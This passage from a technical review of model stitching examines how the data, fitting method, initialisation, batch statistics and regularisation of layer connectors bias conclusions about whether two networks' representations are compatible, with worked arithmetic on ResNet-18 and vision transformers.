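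Averaging the scores changes the ranking but doesn't answer the objection about abnormal activations, because block 8 still reaches the first block's receiver through activations that the detector always recognises. Such activations may be enough for a working hybrid, but they don't show that the two layers represent images in the same way.

*Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* treats a better score than self-stitching as a success. Its hybrids of the vision models DINOv2 and SigLIP2 could be more accurate than linear classifiers on either model alone, but the extra trained connector might have explained the gain. As a control, the researchers inserted an identical connector into each model at the same depth and trained it the same way. The hybrids still did better at every cut tested, which the paper attributes to complementary knowledge in the two models. By the standard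 of the layer tests, a foreign layer that beats a network's own layer would instead be a sign that the measure has failed.

The known answer is also doubtful for retrained transformers. Even CKA, the best method, found the counterpart only 35% of the time. All the measures may be poor for transformers, or a block's closest match in a retrained transformer may often lie at another depth. These tests can't distinguish the two explanations, because they treat the counterpart as the correct match. The self test doesn't have this problem, since a representation is identical to itself.

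All these experiments used image models, and Balogh and Jelasity acknowledge that their work lacks tests outside image processing. Sanyal and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from language models. They joined early blocks of Llama 3.2 1B to late blocks of the 3B version, choosing the cuts either by counting layers or by comparing the next-word predictions that linear probes read from each layer.

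On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the smaller hybrid with similarity-based cuts scored 0.593 on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with reference answers. The smaller hybrid with cuts based on layer counts scored 0.576, although it had slightly more parameters. For the larger hybrids, the scores were 0.645 with similarity-based cuts and 0.631 with cuts based on layer counts. These small differences suggest that position alone is not the best way to match layers in models of different sizes. The experiment did not test whether a language model's layers match themselves best, or whether they match their counterparts in a retrained copy.

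## How much data the connector sees, and how it is fitted

The amount of data used to fit a connector can bias the result in either direction. With too few images, the connector fits accidental patterns, and compatible representations look incompatible on new inputs. With many labelled images, task-loss matching can teach the connector part of the task, such as recognising cats, and incompatible representations may look compatible. Measuring accuracy on test images reveals the first problem, because the accidental patterns don't recur there, but not the second, because a connector that has learned to recognise cats can also recognise them in new photographs.

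### Direct matching from 100 images

Balogh and Jelasity computed each direct-matching connector from 100 CIFAR-10 training images. Each spatial position in an image's feature map counts as one row of data, and in ResNet-18 the grid of positions shrinks as the number of channels grows. The table covers connectors between layers of equal width and assumes a 32 × 32 starting grid, which is usual for CIFAR-10.

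| Stage | Channels | Grid | Rows | Unknowns per output channel | Error on new data ÷ noise floor | Parameters in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 32 × 32 | 102,400 | 65 | 1.001 | 4,160 |
| 2 | 128 | 16 × 16 | 25,600 | 129 | 1.005 | 16,512 |
| 3 | 256 | 8 × 8 | 6,400 | 257 | 1.04 | 65,792 |
| 4 | 512 | 4 × 4 | 1,600 | 513 | 1.47 | 262,656 |

The noise floor is the squared error of the best possible affine map. For $n$ independent rows, $p$ unknowns and normally distributed inputs and noise, the expected error of a least-squares fit on new data is

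$$\text{noise floor} \times \left(1 + \frac{p}{n - p - 1}\right).$$

In the last stage, the expected error on new images is 1 + 513/1,086, or about 1.47, times the noise floor. On the 100 images used for the fit, it is 0.68 times the noise floor. If the best affine map has an R² of 0.5, the fitted connector will have an R² of about 0.66 on those 100 images and 0.26 on new ones.

Real positions are not independent, which increases the factor. If the 16 positions of each image came in eight identical pairs, there would be only 800 different rows, and the factor would rise to 2.8.

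A shortage of rows can also favour the wrong layer, because a narrow source has fewer unknowns to fit. When the target is the last block, fitting multiplies the expected unexplained variance by 1.47 for the true counterpart, but by only 1.19 for a source with 256 channels resized to the 4 × 4 grid. If the best possible maps leave 40% of the variance unexplained for the counterpart and 45% for the narrower block, the expected figures after fitting are 59% and 54%, so the narrower block looks closer. This can't have happened often, since the distance left by direct matching still identified the counterpart in 92.5% of cases.

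The last stage may have had even less data than the table suggests. Balogh and Jelasity describe their network as the ResNet-18 from the torchvision library with a different first convolution. If that is the only change, the network keeps a pooling layer that halves the grid before the first block. The last stage would then have 2 × 2 positions per image, so the 100 images would give 400 rows for 513 unknowns. With fewer rows than unknowns, least squares can fit those images perfectly even if the two representations have nothing in common.

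Their small vision transformers had more rows per unknown. Each image gives 65 tokens of 192 numbers, so 100 images give 6,500 rows for 193 unknowns and a factor of 1.03. However, the classifier uses only one token per image, so after the last block only 100 of the 6,500 rows affect the output, and the connector is fitted mostly to tokens that don't. Language models can easily supply many rows. With tokens of 4,096 numbers, 100,000 tokens of text would give a factor of 1.04 if the tokens were independent.

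### Running batch statistics

Athanasiadis and colleagues argued in 2025 that direct matching had been at a disadvantage in such comparisons because it used few samples and did not account for the running batch statistics. Task-loss matching started from the same 100-image solution but then trained for 30 passes through the data. If those passes covered the whole training set, as is usual, task-loss matching used 500 times as many images as direct matching.

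Batch normalisation layers collect running averages of each channel's mean and variance during training and use them at test time. In a receiver, these averages come from the activations its own early layers produce, and a connector's output may have a different mean and variance.

Least squares makes such a difference likely because its output varies less than the target. On the images used for fitting, the output has only a fraction R² of the target's variance, so with an R² of 0.64 its standard deviation is 0.8 times the target's. If the next convolution's output shrinks by the same factor, the normalisation layer's output is also too small, because the layer still divides by the old standard deviation. Updating the statistics corrects the scale but can't restore information the connector has lost.

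Athanasiadis and colleagues therefore fitted the direct-matching objective by gradient descent on the training set. They froze everything except the connector and the batch statistics of both networks.

The arithmetic supports their objection about sample size mainly for the last stage of ResNet-18, and small samples don't explain all the failures of direct matching. Csiszárik and colleagues computed their least-squares connectors from the training set, which gives 3.2 million rows for 65 unknowns at the end of ResNet-20 and even more rows at earlier cuts. Accuracy still collapsed at several layers. Sampling error can't have contributed to this, though outdated batch statistics may have.

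Updating the statistics also has a drawback, because the connector is then no longer the only part that adapts. If the front network was trained on other images, updating its statistics changes the source representation too. A fair baseline would be the intact second network with its statistics updated on the same images.

Papers differ in whether they update the batch normalisation statistics while training the connector. *Sharing Knowledge without Sharing Data* (Guijt, Thierens and colleagues, 2025), which combines networks that outline structures in medical scans, keeps them fixed. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* apparently updates them for ordinary images but freezes them for the synthetic images, to avoid accumulating errors. Its two conditions therefore differ in how they treat these statistics as well as in the images. This is unlikely to explain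 its main findings, because vision transformers showed similar trends and standard ones have no batch normalisation.

### When there are enough labels to learn the task

A connector between two 512-channel layers has 262,656 parameters, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so there are more than five parameters per label. This ratio alone doesn't show how much the connector can learn, because the receiver may make many of the parameters redundant.

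The last cut in ResNet-18 is the clearest case. The receiver there only averages each channel over the grid and applies a linear classifier with weights $V$. If $\bar{x}$ is the average of the source activations over all positions, the ten logits are

$$V(M\bar{x} + b) + c = (VM)\,\bar{x} + \text{constant}.$$

As long as the ten rows of $V$ are linearly independent, $VM$ can be any $10 \times 512$ matrix. The connector and receiver together can therefore represent exactly the linear classifiers on $\bar{x}$. Task-loss matching at this cut amounts to training a linear probe with 5,130 effective parameters, for which 50,000 labels are plenty. A good score means that the source separates the classes, regardless of what the receiver learned.

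A larger training set can't stop the connector from learning the task itself, because more labels make that fit more accurate. Bansal and colleagues use an untrained front network as a control. Its connector should be trained on as many labels as the trained network's connector, because a connector that can't learn the task from 1,000 labels may learn it from 50,000.

Athanasiadis and colleagues found that their ordinary networks had 0% accuracy on adversarial images, but hybrids of two such networks could reach high accuracy when the connector was fitted with task-loss or soft-label matching. Since neither network had this ability, the hybrid must have acquired it while the connector was being fitted. With direct matching and FuLA, hybrids had above-zero accuracy on adversarial images only if at least one of the networks had been trained to resist attacks.

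### Starting points and local minima

Direct matching with a closed-form solution needs no initialization. Objectives that pass through the receiver need gradient descent, and the result can depend on the initial weights. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models (2023)* lists this non-deterministic training as a source of instability in stitching results.

Csiszárik and colleagues tested how a connector's starting point affects its accuracy, using three pairs of Tiny-10 networks, their small convolutional classifier. At each of eight layers, they trained connectors from 50 random starts and 50 starts at the least-squares solution. Most connectors reached similar accuracy, but some got stuck in poor local minima. Those that started from the least-squares solution did consistently well.

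Accuracy varied most between connectors in the early layers. For the first layer, the published histograms extend down to a relative accuracy of about 0.4 or lower. From the third layer on, all the connectors for a given pair are within about two percentage points of each other. An experimenter who trained only one connector could therefore have concluded, because of an unlucky random start, that the first layers of two networks were incompatible.

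Connectors are probably harder to fit at early cuts because many nonlinear layers follow them. If only averaging and a linear classifier follow, the cross-entropy is convex in the connector's parameters, so it has no poor local minima.

There is similar evidence from Csiszárik and colleagues, who averaged good connectors at the first three layers and got poor ones. The loss is not convex there, because with a convex loss the average of two connectors can never have a higher loss than the worse of the two.

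Two connectors can both be good even if their average is poor. Suppose the source and target are the same single number $x$, and the receiver uses only its absolute value, which two ReLU neurons can compute. Multiplying by 1 and multiplying by −1 are both perfect connectors, but their average is multiplication by 0, which turns every input into 0.

A fitted connector's score is a lower bound on what its family of transformations can achieve, apart from sampling error in the test. Fitting from several random starts tightens the bound. If each start has an independent 40% chance of failing, five starts will all fail about 1% of the time. The experimenter should pick the best connector on separate validation images, because picking it on the test images would inflate the score.

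The bound does not apply to compatibility, though, because further restarts may only find a connector that has learned the task better.

Starting the connector from a least-squares solution has become common. *Stitchable Neural Networks (2023)*, which joins pretrained networks to offer different trade-offs between speed and accuracy, computes this solution from 100 random training images by default, then trains the connectors and networks together. This training can correct a poor start, but it also changes the networks, so the final accuracy is not evidence that the original representations were compatible.

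### Which images to use

Csiszárik and colleagues, Balogh and Jelasity, and Athanasiadis and colleagues all fit their connectors to training images and score them on test images. The two networks were usually trained on these same images, and trained classifiers tend to separate the classes more cleanly on their training images than on new ones. A connector fitted to the training images may therefore use directions that are less reliable on new images.

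Held-out images would avoid this. Direct matching needs no labels, so images for it are easy to find. Half of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images would give 80,000 rows in the last stage of ResNet-18, enough for a factor of 1.006 if the rows were independent. Task-loss matching would have only 5,000 labels from the same images.

Choosing images to fit the connector is harder when the two networks were trained on different datasets, because at least one network was not trained on the images used. Guijt and colleagues consider hospitals and other institutions that can share trained networks but not patient data. Each institution must fit the connector to its own scans, which were not used to train the other institution's network.

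When Csiszárik and colleagues joined the front of their ImageNet network to the CelebA receiver, they fitted the connector to CelebA photographs. With soft-label matching, relative accuracy fell from 99.8% at the earliest tested cut to 97.0% at the last. Measured as a share of the intact network's gain over guessing, accuracy fell much further, from 98% to 76%. When both networks had been trained on CelebA, the stitched network lost no accuracy at the last cut.

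Even the 76% result is weak evidence about the receiver. In the standard Inception V1, only averaging and a linear layer follow the last block, so the argument about linear probes applies again. The connector also had ample data, about 162,000 training images, to learn how ImageNet features predict face attributes.

### Ridge penalties and early stopping

When data are short, a penalty on large weights can reduce the error on new images. Ridge regression adds $\lambda \lVert W \rVert_F^2$ to the squared error. With a centred source table $X$ and target table $Y$, the solution is

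$$W = (X^{\mathsf T}X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^{\mathsf T} Y .$$

In the ResNet-18 last-stage example again, there are 1,600 independent rows and the best possible R² is 0.5. If the source coordinates are uncorrelated, have equal variance and are equally useful on average, the best ridge penalty lowers the error factor from 1.47 to about 1.29. The R² on new images rises from 0.26 to 0.35, which recovers over a third of the lost R², but a few hundred more images would help more. With 500 images, the number that *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* uses for its starting connectors, the factor is 1.07 without any penalty.

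Ridge also biases the connector towards zero, shrinking it most along the directions with the least variance, even though the receiver may depend on them. In self-stitching, this moves the solution away from the identity map. Penalising the distance from the identity instead would avoid this, but makes sense only when the two layers share coordinates.

Athanasiadis and colleagues use a small weight decay of 0.0001 with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight. This combination may have contributed to the failure of soft-label matching at self-stitching on the larger transformer. At a perfect match, the soft-label loss has no gradient, so only weight decay moves the connector, and Adam can turn even a very small gradient into a step of normal size.

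Early stopping is another way to limit what a connector learns. If training starts at the least-squares solution, stopping immediately gives direct matching, and continuing until training levels off gives task-loss or soft-label matching. Csiszárik and colleagues chose 30 passes because training always levelled off before then, so their results describe fully trained connectors. Balogh and Jelasity adopted the same settings. Stopping earlier might have kept more of their connectors' outputs within the receiver's normal range but reduced accuracy somewhat.

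All three groups make their main comparisons at fixed sample sizes. Csiszárik and colleagues report that CKA hardly changes between 2,500 and 10,000 images, but CKA has no connector to fit. Athanasiadis and colleagues come closer to testing the effect of sample size on connectors by fitting them on one CIFAR-10 class, then two, and so on. But each added class brings 5,000 more images, so the variety and the amount of data change together.

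A more informative experiment would fit the same connector to 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 images from all classes, with both a trained and an untrained front network. If the trained network's score levelled off after a few hundred images while the untrained one's stayed low, the connector would probably be using structure the two trained networks share. If both scores kept rising with the number of labels, the connector would more likely be learning the task.
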